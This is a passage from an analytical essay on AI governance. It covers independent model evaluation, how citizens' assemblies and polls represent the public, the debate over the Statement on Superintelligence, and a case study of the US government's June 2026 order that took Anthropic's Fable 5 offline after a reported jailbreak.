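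Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". A link to a donor is not evidence that anyone changed a finding, and most people who can assess a frontier model learned how to do it in or near the industry. The second article also argues, more convincingly, that even an evaluator with no ties to the industry has a reason to soften its criticism if the company decides whom to invite back. The fourth condition in the letter forbids retaliation, but a company could still choose a different evaluator the next year. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors to companies at random, which would address this problem better than any disclosure form, provided that the company being assessed did not control the assignments.

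The same concern applies to *Trust Needs Evidence*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, which discloses this and says that donations do not influence its findings. That may well be true, but when a think tank with those donors helps define independent evaluation, governments should get a second opinion, ideally from people the companies do not fund.

MAP-AI's signatories worried that the new alarm about frontier AI would draw attention away from harms that researchers had documented for years, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label data. They asked governments not to use urgency as an excuse for closed processes. They wanted people from outside the companies to be closely involved in lawmaking, to guard against both regulatory capture and "inappropriate government action". The other letters cover this second danger less. A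 government that can examine every frontier model could use what it learns for surveillance or weapons. People who live under a repressive government have more reason than most to consider that risk.

They also opposed a comprehensive treaty with a single global regulator, preferring several initiatives that fit together. This differs from the scientists' Venice plan for an international body, though such a body could perhaps be one of those initiatives.

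Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared its letter with three others and found that all four treat independent oversight as essential and three call for shared standards. But the letters had a "relatively small number of overlapping signatories", which Pielemeier takes as a sign that the groups are not coordinating.

The small overlap is less surprising given that only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, while the *Minimum Conditions* letter is about evaluators who are independent of those companies. Few people were likely to sign both. A lack of overlap between the other three would be more significant, because an academic in Delhi or Nairobi could have signed any of them. An academic who did not sign may not have been asked, or may have thought that employee-level access to a company in San Francisco would do little for people at home.

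Because of this separation, the American government could fund research on pacing tools, do nothing about evaluators, and still claim to have answered an open letter. A company could make the same claim by admitting evaluators on generous terms while continuing to ignore the people who label its data. MAP-AI's signatories want the next AI summit, in Geneva, to hold governments and companies to the commitments they have already made. No previous summit has had a procedure for doing so.

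## How the public is represented

Most people affected by AI will never attend a summit or sign an open letter, so governments, campaigners and pollsters speak for them. In a few experiments, organisers have instead selected ordinary people at random and asked for their views directly. Each of these groups has a different claim to represent the public, and each leaves some people out.

### Four claims to speak for the public

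An elected government has the strongest claim to represent the public, because voters can remove it and it can make a company obey. But each voter gets one vote for a whole programme, so somebody who backs a party for its tax policy cannot vote separately against its AI policy. A government also answers only to its own electorate. People in Kenya may use an American model, or label the data that trained it, but they cannot vote out the officials who decided how much testing it needed.

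Civil society organisations can speak up for people whom the majority ignores, and they can follow slow negotiations that few voters have time for. Some, such as trade unions, have members who elect their leaders. Many groups that work on AI have donors and staff instead of members, so the people they speak for cannot replace their leaders. Which groups can attend depends on money and visas, as civil society coalitions complained after the Geneva meeting.

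A survey of a representative sample gives people weight in proportion to their numbers, whether or not they belong to an organisation. But respondents answer questions somebody else wrote, often about subjects they have hardly considered. They also have no chance to object when a minister or a campaigner misreads the result.

Selection by lot, or sortition, is meant to give members of the public time to consider an issue. The organisers of a citizens' assembly draw a group that roughly matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations, without having to win an election or please a donor. Their claim to represent the public rests on the idea that other people would reach similar conclusions if they had the same time and information.

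The philosopher Cristina Lafont argued in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that an assembly's resemblance to the public is a poor reason for everyone else to accept its conclusions. After weeks of learning, the members may no longer think like the people they resemble, and those people never authorised them to decide anything. Lafont would still use assemblies to start public debates, but not to settle them. Public panels on AI have mostly had that kind of role so far, but only because no one offered them a larger one.

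### People whom all four methods miss

None of these methods works well for people who live under governments they did not elect, or for people without internet access. The five coalitions noted in their report on Geneva, published by the Global Network Initiative, that the 2.2 billion people who are offline are also largely absent from the data used to build AI systems. Yet AI already changes the schools, jobs and health care of people who have never used it, as Davies told the UN in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

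| Who speaks | For people under an unelected government | For people without internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Hold a seat at the UN, but the people cannot remove them | Count these people's votes equally, where there are elections |
| Civil society organisations | May be illegal, under state control or in exile | May know them well, but often cannot afford to reach Geneva |
| Pollsters | May hear only what respondents think is safe to say | Miss them in online surveys; interviews in person cost more |
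| Citizens chosen by lot | May face pressure before the meeting or punishment after it | Can include them if local organisers recruit them and provide a connection |

An organiser with enough money can largely solve the problem of internet access by sending interviewers to a village or paying for a room, a computer and an interpreter.

People who live under a repressive government are much harder to represent. Excluding their government from the UN would not help, because they would lose their only official voice and other states would lose the chance to bargain with that government. Anonymity protects a survey respondent better than an assembly member, who has to talk to strangers for days. Exiled campaigners and confidential surveys may be the best available evidence of what these people want, though neither is very good evidence.

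### Should everyone affected have a say?

Many arguments for hearing the public rest on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle is closely related to the norm that Taggart and Abraham found underlying multi-stakeholder governance.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) argued that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, then in principle virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Suppose a regulator in California must decide whether a company may release the weights of a powerful model. If the regulator allows it, criminals might use the model to attack a hospital in Manila. If the regulator refuses, the hospital is safe from that attack. Whether people in Manila are affected therefore depends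 on the decision, which may itself depend on whether they take part. To avoid this circularity, the vote has to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Other options could also have been on the agenda, and those would affect still more people.

A worldwide electorate seems easier to justify for frontier AI than for a local decision like adding a bus lane, because the most serious AI risks, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help, could reach people anywhere. Goodin recognised that such an electorate was impractical and considered weaker remedies, in which a smaller group could decide on its own if the law limited the harm it could do to outsiders or if it had to compensate them.

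Critics reply that some decisions belong to one person, even when they affect others. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on it. This argument is a good defence of a company's right to choose the colour of its app or the price of a subscription. It is much less convincing as a defence of risking other people's lives, because nobody has a private right to do that.

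Another answer is that only those who must obey a decision should have a say in it. This matches how states make laws and treaties, and it keeps the list of voters short. But the hospital in Manila would have no say, because it does not have to obey the Californian regulator.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggested a compromise in which people's power over a decision grows with their stake in it. Workers who label violent images would then have more influence over the rules for labelling than people who occasionally use a chatbot. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and that person gains a lot of power over the result. Measuring stakes might also make little difference for an extreme risk, since almost everyone's life would be at stake.

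The principle is easier to defend if a "say" can be less than a vote. People who cannot help decide can still inform or advise the decision-makers, or check afterwards what they did. A survey or an assembly is then a reasonable way to include a billion people. But a government could also invite comments through a web form, read none of them and announce that it had heard everyone affected. How much the public's say matters therefore depends on what has happened when organisers asked for it.

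### Eleven people beside the Bletchley summit

In November 2023, Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have more power over data and AI, ran the People's Panel on AI alongside the Bletchley summit. Its eleven members were ordinary people chosen by lottery, with no particular experience of AI governance. Over four days they watched webcasts from the summit, went to public events held around it, and questioned experts who had attended.

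The panel called for a global body on AI in which citizens would work with governments, companies and academics. It also wanted training for people whose jobs would change, and a national conversation about AI that would continue after the summit.

The panel suggests that members of the public could have taken part in the summit, since four days was evidently enough for them to learn what it was about and form views on it. There is less evidence that anyone at the summit listened to them. Davies, who led the panel's development, fairly credits the members with nuanced recommendations, but the claim that these added depth to the summit's discussions is generous. Governments published their declaration on the summit's first day, while the panel was still learning, and no decision is known to have changed because of the panel. Eleven people are also too few to show what the British public thinks.

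### Forty-one experts and 48,000 respondents

Some exercises cited as public input did not involve the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) gathered the views of 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind, the OECD, Brookings and several universities. In March 2023 they submitted 224 ideas through an online survey. They then commented and voted on each other's proposals, and finished with a one-hour call. They could take part anonymously throughout, which may have made employees of well-known organisations more candid.

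The participants were specialists who received no briefing and presumably did not need one. They proposed a scientific body on AI like the IPCC, a database of AI accidents, and bodies of representative users through which citizens could raise concerns with policymakers, among other ideas. They cast 458 votes on 156 proposals for principles and actions, about three per proposal, so a single participant could move a proposal far up the list.

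The UN now has a scientific panel, but so many others had also proposed one that these 41 people cannot be credited with it. Governments did not create the bodies of representative users.

The survey that campaigners cite most often is far larger. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that university researchers worked with the accounting firm KPMG to question more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In the submission to the UN, Davies cites the survey's finding that 70% of people, including a majority in every country, see regulation of AI as necessary, but wrongly gives the number of countries as 42.

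The 70% who agreed that regulation was necessary were answering a broad question. A respondent who wanted a modest privacy law and one who wanted a ban on superintelligence could both have agreed. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports separately on whether people thought existing laws were adequate and on who they thought should regulate AI. The 70% figure is good evidence against the claim that the public wants AI left alone, but it does not establish support for an international regulator or for any of the plans that scientists and companies have published. Respondents also had no chance to learn about the subject first, as members of an assembly would.

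Surveys also often fail to change decisions. Davies cites British polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which the share of people who wanted laws on AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The British government had still not produced that legislation when Davies wrote in 2026. Voters care about many other things, so a party can safely ignore a demand that most people support if few would change their vote over it.

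Researchers have studied public attitudes to AI extensively. *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* (Davies and Colom, 2025) mentions a review of more than 320 pieces of international evidence. The quality was mixed, and the reviewers found gaps in what is known about AI's effects on marginalised groups. Another large, similar survey would probably add little unless it reached people the earlier ones missed.

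### Deliberation across borders

The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds of questions about AI, put to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, holds a round every other month, using an online tool that collects participants' reasons as well as their answers. The organisers describe the sample as globally representative, but it could hardly represent people who are offline. Each round had about 860 people on average, which would be about twelve per country if all 70 took part, so the results are safer to use for broad patterns than for comparing individual countries.

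In the project's data, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, which complicates the view that elected governments speak for the public on AI. Only about 34% trusted AI companies, compared with 55% who trusted the chatbots themselves. Trusting a chatbot to answer a question is different from wanting it to govern, and people often complain about politicians they would not want to lose. Still, ministers who defend closed negotiations on the grounds that voters have already chosen their representatives should recognize that many voters think poorly of those representatives.

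The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the organisation's Weval project, which tests models on matters such as cultural competence and moral reasoning, influenced how developers tuned models and planned releases in 2025. It also reports that Weval gave assessments to the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka. This account comes from the dialogues' organiser and concerns tests of models more than the dialogues themselves, so it is weak evidence that public opinion changed a product.

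In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of people, then survey them again after they have received balanced information, discussed it in small groups and put questions to experts. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one online about AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India, in partnership with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them also served as experts.

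The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. After discussion, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They preferred an agent that asks about their culture to one that guesses it from their language or location.

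These views are sensible, and a company could build all of them into a product, but none of the companies has reported changing a decision as a result. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer at Cohere, said that participants' opinions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that the company heard support for what it was already doing. The public and Cohere may well agree, but an exercise like this is more convincing when its sponsor can name something it changed as a result.

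An earlier forum that Stanford ran for Meta reached people developers hear from less often. According to Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, about 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Each country's sample deliberated separately, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. A control group of about 1,000 other people answered the same surveys without deliberating, so the researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway. The People's Panel could not do this. The Saudi sample also shows that an organiser can consult people who have no national elections, at least about how a chatbot should behave. Asking them how their government should use AI would be much riskier.

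The clearest report of a changed decision comes from a much more modest project in Britain, where the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI in 2025. Teachers ran the discussions with a toolkit, and more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, including pupils with additional educational needs. The students stressed the importance of relationships between students and teachers. Davies reports that the project led the government to change its standards for generative AI in schools, but this account also comes from an interested party, since Davies's organisation lists the project as its own work. The project may have had more effect than the others because the department that commissioned it also wrote the standards.

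### The citizens' track

At the UN, nobody with power over the outcome has asked the public a question of that kind. In October 2025, a few weeks after governments settled how the Global Dialogue would work, Davies and Colom proposed a permanent way for citizens to take part. They pointed to climate summits, where campaigners had pressed for a similar "citizens' track". Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports that more than 50 people joined a meeting to start work on the idea for AI. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) dates the full proposal to 6 July 2026, the day the Dialogue opened, and lists the university, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Iswe Foundation as the organisations behind it.

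The proposal combines local and global deliberation. People in many countries would hold community assemblies, in their own languages and according to local customs, to learn about AI and decide what they wanted from it. A transnational assembly would consider questions that no single community can settle. The results of both would go to the UN through "docking points", Davies's term in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* for places in an official process where decision-makers have to hear and consider them.

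The submission to the UN suggests several ways for citizens to take part in the Global Dialogue. They could contribute before the co-chairs fix the agenda and have slots in the main programme. During the meeting, members of an assembly at home could question experts in Geneva or New York by video. Afterwards, someone would track what happened to their ideas and report back to them. This follow-up would be the most valuable of these measures, and it is close to what civil society organisations requested before the Geneva meeting.

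The track would also connect with the scientific panel. Davies and Colom wanted the panel's remit to include public attitudes and its members to include people who study them. The submission asked for the panel's report to address gaps in the evidence about what the public thinks. The panel could do this without new permission from governments, because its members choose their own themes. It would fit their mandate to summarise research, since what people in Nigeria think about AI is as much a question of fact as how often a model fails a test. It would also help governments decide which risks to accept, provided that nobody presented a majority opinion as a scientific finding.

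So far, the UN has let supporters of a citizens' track use its venues but has given the track no official role. Supporters launched the white paper at the UN's Geneva headquarters and at a nearby university. On 8 July they held a workshop in the Palais des Nations, during a day of events for 180 people. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) groups the attendees as civil society, standards bodies and foundations, academics, government representatives, industry and think tanks. None of these categories is for ordinary members of the public, so even the people designing the track were mostly professionals. The workshop's organisers said they hoped to create docking points in time for the next Dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. The co-chairs' main findings, as the UN Innovation Network reports them, support "multistakeholder engagement" but do not mention a citizens'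 track.

At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) reported that the track had no dedicated budget, though its staff were planning a small unit to run it. They hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the second Dialogue in May 2027, about nine months later. The assemblies would need to finish well before then, because governments will negotiate their common understandings in advance. A recommendation that arrived during the meeting would be too late, as the People's Panel was in 2023.

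### Cost, framing and being ignored

Organisers have shown that a global assembly can be run, though a sceptical official could object that it costs too much for what it produces. A civic assembly on climate and food in 2026 had 105 members from 60 countries, who met online twice a week for seven weeks, according to Democracy Without Borders. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes how the organisers used an algorithm to pick points on a map, weighted towards populous areas and regions that climate change threatens. Local organisations then found candidates near each point and supported those the organisers selected.

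This method can reach people whom an online form cannot, but it needs partners in dozens of places and still produces only a small assembly. If an assembly of 105 members matched the world's population exactly, about 28 of them would normally be offline. The other members could hear from them, but 28 people are too few to measure what the world's 2.2 billion offline people think.

The track's supporters would reduce the cost by letting communities run their own assemblies with shared materials, as the British classrooms did. But when volunteers choose the members and run the discussion, the results are harder to compare and one enthusiastic group can more easily dominate. Many cheap assemblies would probably be best for teaching people about AI and finding problems that experts had overlooked. A smaller assembly drawn by lot would be better evidence of what an informed public would choose.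 Organisers who can afford only one of these approaches should decide which purpose matters more to them, and should not claim to have achieved both.

The objection about framing is more serious. Whoever writes the question and invites the experts can influence the answer without lying. According to Meta, the guiding questions in Stanford's 2025 forum were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether a government should be able to keep an agent off the market. Participants' openness to risky uses with safeguards may be their real opinion, but it also suits companies that sell agents. Scholars have started to examine this problem. The Living Library's *big tech driven deliberative projects* introduces a paper by Malkin and Alnemr on the origins, remit and results of such projects.

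Campaigners can frame a discussion too. The citizens' track's supporters already believe that the public should have more power over AI, and the Iswe Foundation, which published their white paper, also organises global assemblies. They have good reasons for their view, but an assembly that used only their materials would probably agree with them. The usual remedy is to have people who disagree with each other approve the briefing, and to publish it. Stanford had outsiders check its materials, which solves part of the problem. Members should also be able to add their own questions and call a witness the organisers did not choose, because even a balanced briefing can address the wrong question.

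Even a well-run assembly can have no effect and leave its members more cynical. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". The government later dropped or weakened many of them, and the members gave it poor marks. Officials do not have to adopt every recommendation, since the members have no mandate from voters and may be wrong, but Macron had raised expectations that the government did not meet.

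*From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) argues that assemblies should be lasting institutions, embedded in law, parliamentary rules or binding policy, so that they do not depend on one politician's enthusiasm. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had such an arrangement since 2019. A permanent council of citizens sets the topics for assemblies chosen by lot, and the parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The elected members keep the final decision, which answers much of Lafont's objection.

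The UN has no parliament that could pass such a law. The General Assembly could, however, amend the rules of the Dialogue so that the co-chairs had to respond to contributions as well as take account of them. Answering each recommendation in writing would take little effort and would not bind any state to a policy. But the governments with the most to fear from their own citizens' opinions would have to agree to the change, or at least not obstruct it. They might accept a track that held assemblies only in other countries, and organisers would have good reason to avoid places where members could be imprisoned. The track would then underrepresent the people who already have the least say over their own governments.

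## Combining expert judgement with public consent

A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous AI system needs to know how the system behaves, which is mainly a question for experts. It also needs some authority to expose people to the risk, which experts cannot give it. There are four main ways to get both the knowledge and the authority.

The most common way to combine the two is *expert advice*, in which scientists report on the evidence and governments decide how to respond. The UN's scientific panel works this way. The public consents only indirectly, through elections in countries that hold them, and ministers can usually ignore a report without explaining why.

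Under *dual approval*, a project may go ahead only if experts and the public both agree to it, so either group can stop it.

A *mixed body* brings together experts, officials, company representatives and members of the public to make a single decision. The AI for Good Global Commission is a partial example because it includes both heads of government and executives. Members of a mixed body can correct each other during discussion, but those who know most about the technology may dominate, and outsiders cannot tell afterwards whether the members of the public would have agreed to the decision without their influence.

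In a *citizens' hearing*, ordinary people question experts and then make a recommendation, as in a citizens' assembly. The experts are witnesses, and a government usually makes the final decision.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for requiring both expert and public approval is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last at least until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories did not promise to lift it once these conditions were met. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures,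 including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

They also did not say who would certify that either condition had been met. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a scientist and how many dissenters a "broad" scientific consensus can include. Leaving out scientists who work for AI companies would lose a lot of knowledge, but including them would give their employers influence over the result. The UN panel is an obvious candidate for judge, but its co-chairs think that even making policy recommendations would politicise it. If its verdict could end a worldwide prohibition, governments would fight much harder over its membership.

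Public support is easier to measure but harder to define. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an American poll that the institute released with the Statement, in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an AI researcher at MIT, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, some of whom may have had no firm opinion.

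If a poll can show that the public objects, a later poll could presumably show that it has changed its mind, and both sides would argue over the wording of the question. A referendum or parliamentary vote would carry more authority but would normally cover only one country, while a superintelligent system built in California could affect everyone. The public may also be unable to withdraw its consent once such a system exists.

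Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is one of the Statement's most thorough critics. In a debate with Tegmark, published as Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that most definitions would also cover systems people want. His example was an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up many sciences and outperformed any lawyer or programmer, without being dangerous in the way Tegmark feared.

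Ball also thought that researchers could not find out whether superintelligence was safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore need an exception for approved researchers, which would give them a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, or perhaps make them a "global governmental cartel". And a regulator with authority over a technology so general would attract every industry that AI threatened, some of which might demand proof that a new model would not eliminate any jobs.

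Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Lawmakers could list the harms they would not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require companies to show that the risk was low enough. Independent experts with no money at stake would judge the evidence, as they do for medicines. Tegmark also mentioned nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate before construction starts that a meltdown is sufficiently unlikely. Ball answered that aviation regulators check parts and procedures against detailed standards rather than making anyone prove that a plane will never crash, and that no equivalent standards exist for a general AI system.

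Tegmark's reply deals fairly well with the problem of definition, but it also changes the proposal from a ban to a licensing system, as Ball noticed. Medicines regulators get their power from a legislature, and they do not wait for a broad scientific consensus or ask the public to approve each drug. A similar system for AI would be much easier to run than the Statement's two conditions, mainly because the public would no longer have a separate say. The worry about monopoly remains, since a licence to do the most dangerous research is valuable to whoever holds it.

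Other supporters think this kind of criticism misses the purpose of the Statement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who signed it, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that it was meant to make opposition to superintelligence widely known, and that detailed policies could come later. Tegmark similarly observed that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought child labour laws were far easier to put into practice. He also said that a statement simply opposing superintelligence for ever would have provoked no reply, and that the problem was the "until proven safe" part. Mowshowitz thought most people would see that part as a concession to critics.

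People can sign a statement of values without knowing who will apply it, but a legislature has to settle that before it passes a ban. The 71,390 signatures are therefore evidence of concern about superintelligence, but not of support for any particular judge of when it is safe.

### What a second approval adds

To illustrate dual approval with invented numbers, suppose that experts approve 90% of safe AI systems and 10% of unsafe ones, while the public approves 70% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. Suppose also that the two groups err independently, so the public is no more likely to be wrong about a case that the experts got wrong.

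If both groups must approve a system, 63% of safe systems pass (0.9 × 0.7) and 4% of unsafe ones do (0.1 × 0.4). If either group's approval is enough, a system fails only when both reject it, so 97% of safe systems pass (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) and 46% of unsafe ones do (1 − 0.9 × 0.6).

| Rule | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Experts decide alone | 90% | 10% |
| The public decides alone | 70% | 40% |
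| Both must agree, judging independently | 63% | 4% |
| Either is enough, judging independently | 97% | 46% |
| Both must agree, but the public follows the experts | 90% | 10% |

Requiring public approval as well as expert approval prevents more than half of the experts' dangerous mistakes, even though the public is a poor judge on its own. It also blocks many safe systems. If 200 of every 1,000 systems are unsafe, the public's check stops 12 unsafe systems that the experts would have passed, along with 216 safe ones. Losing 18 safe systems to stop one unsafe system is worthwhile if the unsafe one could kill millions of people, but not if it could only give poor homework advice. This is a reason to reserve dual approval for the most extreme risks, as the Statement's signatories do.

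The second check helps only to the extent that the public judges independently of the experts. If the public always follows the experts, the check adds nothing. If it follows them half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, 76.5% of safe systems and 7% of unsafe ones pass. Independence is harder to maintain in mixed bodies and citizens' hearings, where members of the public learn from experts. They will probably become more accurate, but they may also pick up the experts' mistakes. Organisers can reduce this danger by calling experts who disagree, though it is harder to avoid if all the experts rely on the same company's test results.

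The model's biggest omission is consent. Suppose a harmless AI system would put a million people out of work, and the public rejects it for that reason. This rejection counts as an error in the table, although the people who rejected the system may have understood it perfectly well. They have a claim to be asked even if they never catch a mistake the experts missed.

The model also treats every system as either safe or unsafe, leaves out how long each approval takes, and assumes that companies submit the same systems under any rule. But a developer might move abroad to avoid a strict test, or design a system to pass the test without making it safer. For superintelligence, nobody has a record of past decisions from which to estimate how often experts or the public would be right.

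### The shutdown of June 2026

A real decision helps show how the four approaches would work under pressure. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

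Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called American officials about a "jailbreak" its researchers had found, a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the government that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without explaining what it was. An official letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

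The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could use the models. Fortune (2026) explains that the government treats giving a foreigner access to a model as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, although the letter had not told it to do so. The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

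The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for refusing to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. IAPP reports that officials described the controls to Politico as a last resort.

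Anthropic's account of the technique is easier to check. The company later named eight other models that could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. This does not show whether officials acted reasonably given what they knew that Friday, and they may have had other concerns, such as China gaining access to the model.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but it is unclear whether it tried Amazon's technique before the letter went out, roughly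 a day after Amazon's call.

On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

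### The same decision, made four other ways

The decision in June did not follow any of the four approaches. The table compares what happened with what each approach might have produced. The times are rough guesses, based on the assumption that the necessary people and rules were already in place.

| Approach | Who is heard | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Amazon, at least five other companies, Anthropic | The commerce secretary and the White House | About a day |
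| Expert advice | The same companies and independent testers | The commerce secretary, with a written finding | A few days |
| Dual approval | Testers and the public, or its representatives | Either can halt the model; both must agree to its return | Hours to halt; weeks or months to restore |
| Mixed body | Companies, testers, users and allied governments | The members together | Several days |
| Citizens' hearing | Citizens chosen by lot, and their witnesses | The government, after a recommendation | Weeks |

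Expert advice might have helped most, and it would have required the smallest change to the procedure. Anthropic compared the jailbreak technique with other models within hours, so government testers could probably have done the same over a weekend. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would then have known that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. He could still have restricted the model because of China, but he would have had to rely on that reason.

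The effect of dual approval depends on whether a model is available while people decide. If experts and the public both had to agree before the government could withdraw a model, a dangerous one would stay online while they decided. If both had to agree before a company could release it, the argument over Fable would have taken place before 9 June, with no 90-minute deadline. But companies release models so often that the public could not seriously consider each one. The Statement's signatories would require dual approval only for superintelligence.

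A mixed body would have helped people outside the United States most. Allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and they lost access without having any say. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". In a mixed body, those governments could at least have explained how a shutdown would harm them. But it might also have given Amazon and Anthropic a vote on their own dispute, as both have people on the Global Commission. Telling dozens of members how the jailbreak worked would also have made a leak more likely.

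Citizens could not have dealt with the problem on a Friday night, and they would have had little to add on whether the technique was new. They could have helped beforehand by considering how serious a flaw must be to justify recalling a model that people rely on, or whether foreigners living in the United States should lose access while Americans keep it. They could also have reviewed the decision afterwards. The panel held alongside the Bletchley summit needed only four days, so a panel recruited in advance could have reported well before the controls ended. But its members would have struggled to judge an order whose text and reasons the government had not published.

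### Speed, consent and the argument from crisis

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, each extra day of consultation would have given attackers another day to use it. Some people think emergencies also offer the best chance of getting international rules. An earlier article in Just Security argued that governments must either change the incentives that discourage AI regulation or wait for a crisis to make the need for it clear.

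*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that most other countries worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Rapid progress may therefore become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. A crisis can suddenly increase the pressure to act and weaken the governments or companies that would otherwise block an agreement. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had held up, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks.

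The paper mainly recommends preparing before a crisis, because governments tend to respond to crises with institutions and plans that already exist. It suggests drafting treaties in advance, with agreed red lines, and giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. Governments would also define beforehand which events trigger emergency powers, subject to democratic accountability.

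This advice is sound, but the claim that only a crisis will produce global rules is less certain. The Council of Europe agreed its AI treaty without waiting for a disaster, although it does not require the United States or China to limit frontier development. The historical cases are also a small selection. Wilkinson and colleagues include Covid-19 as a warning, because the international response was disjointed even though the crisis reached almost every country.

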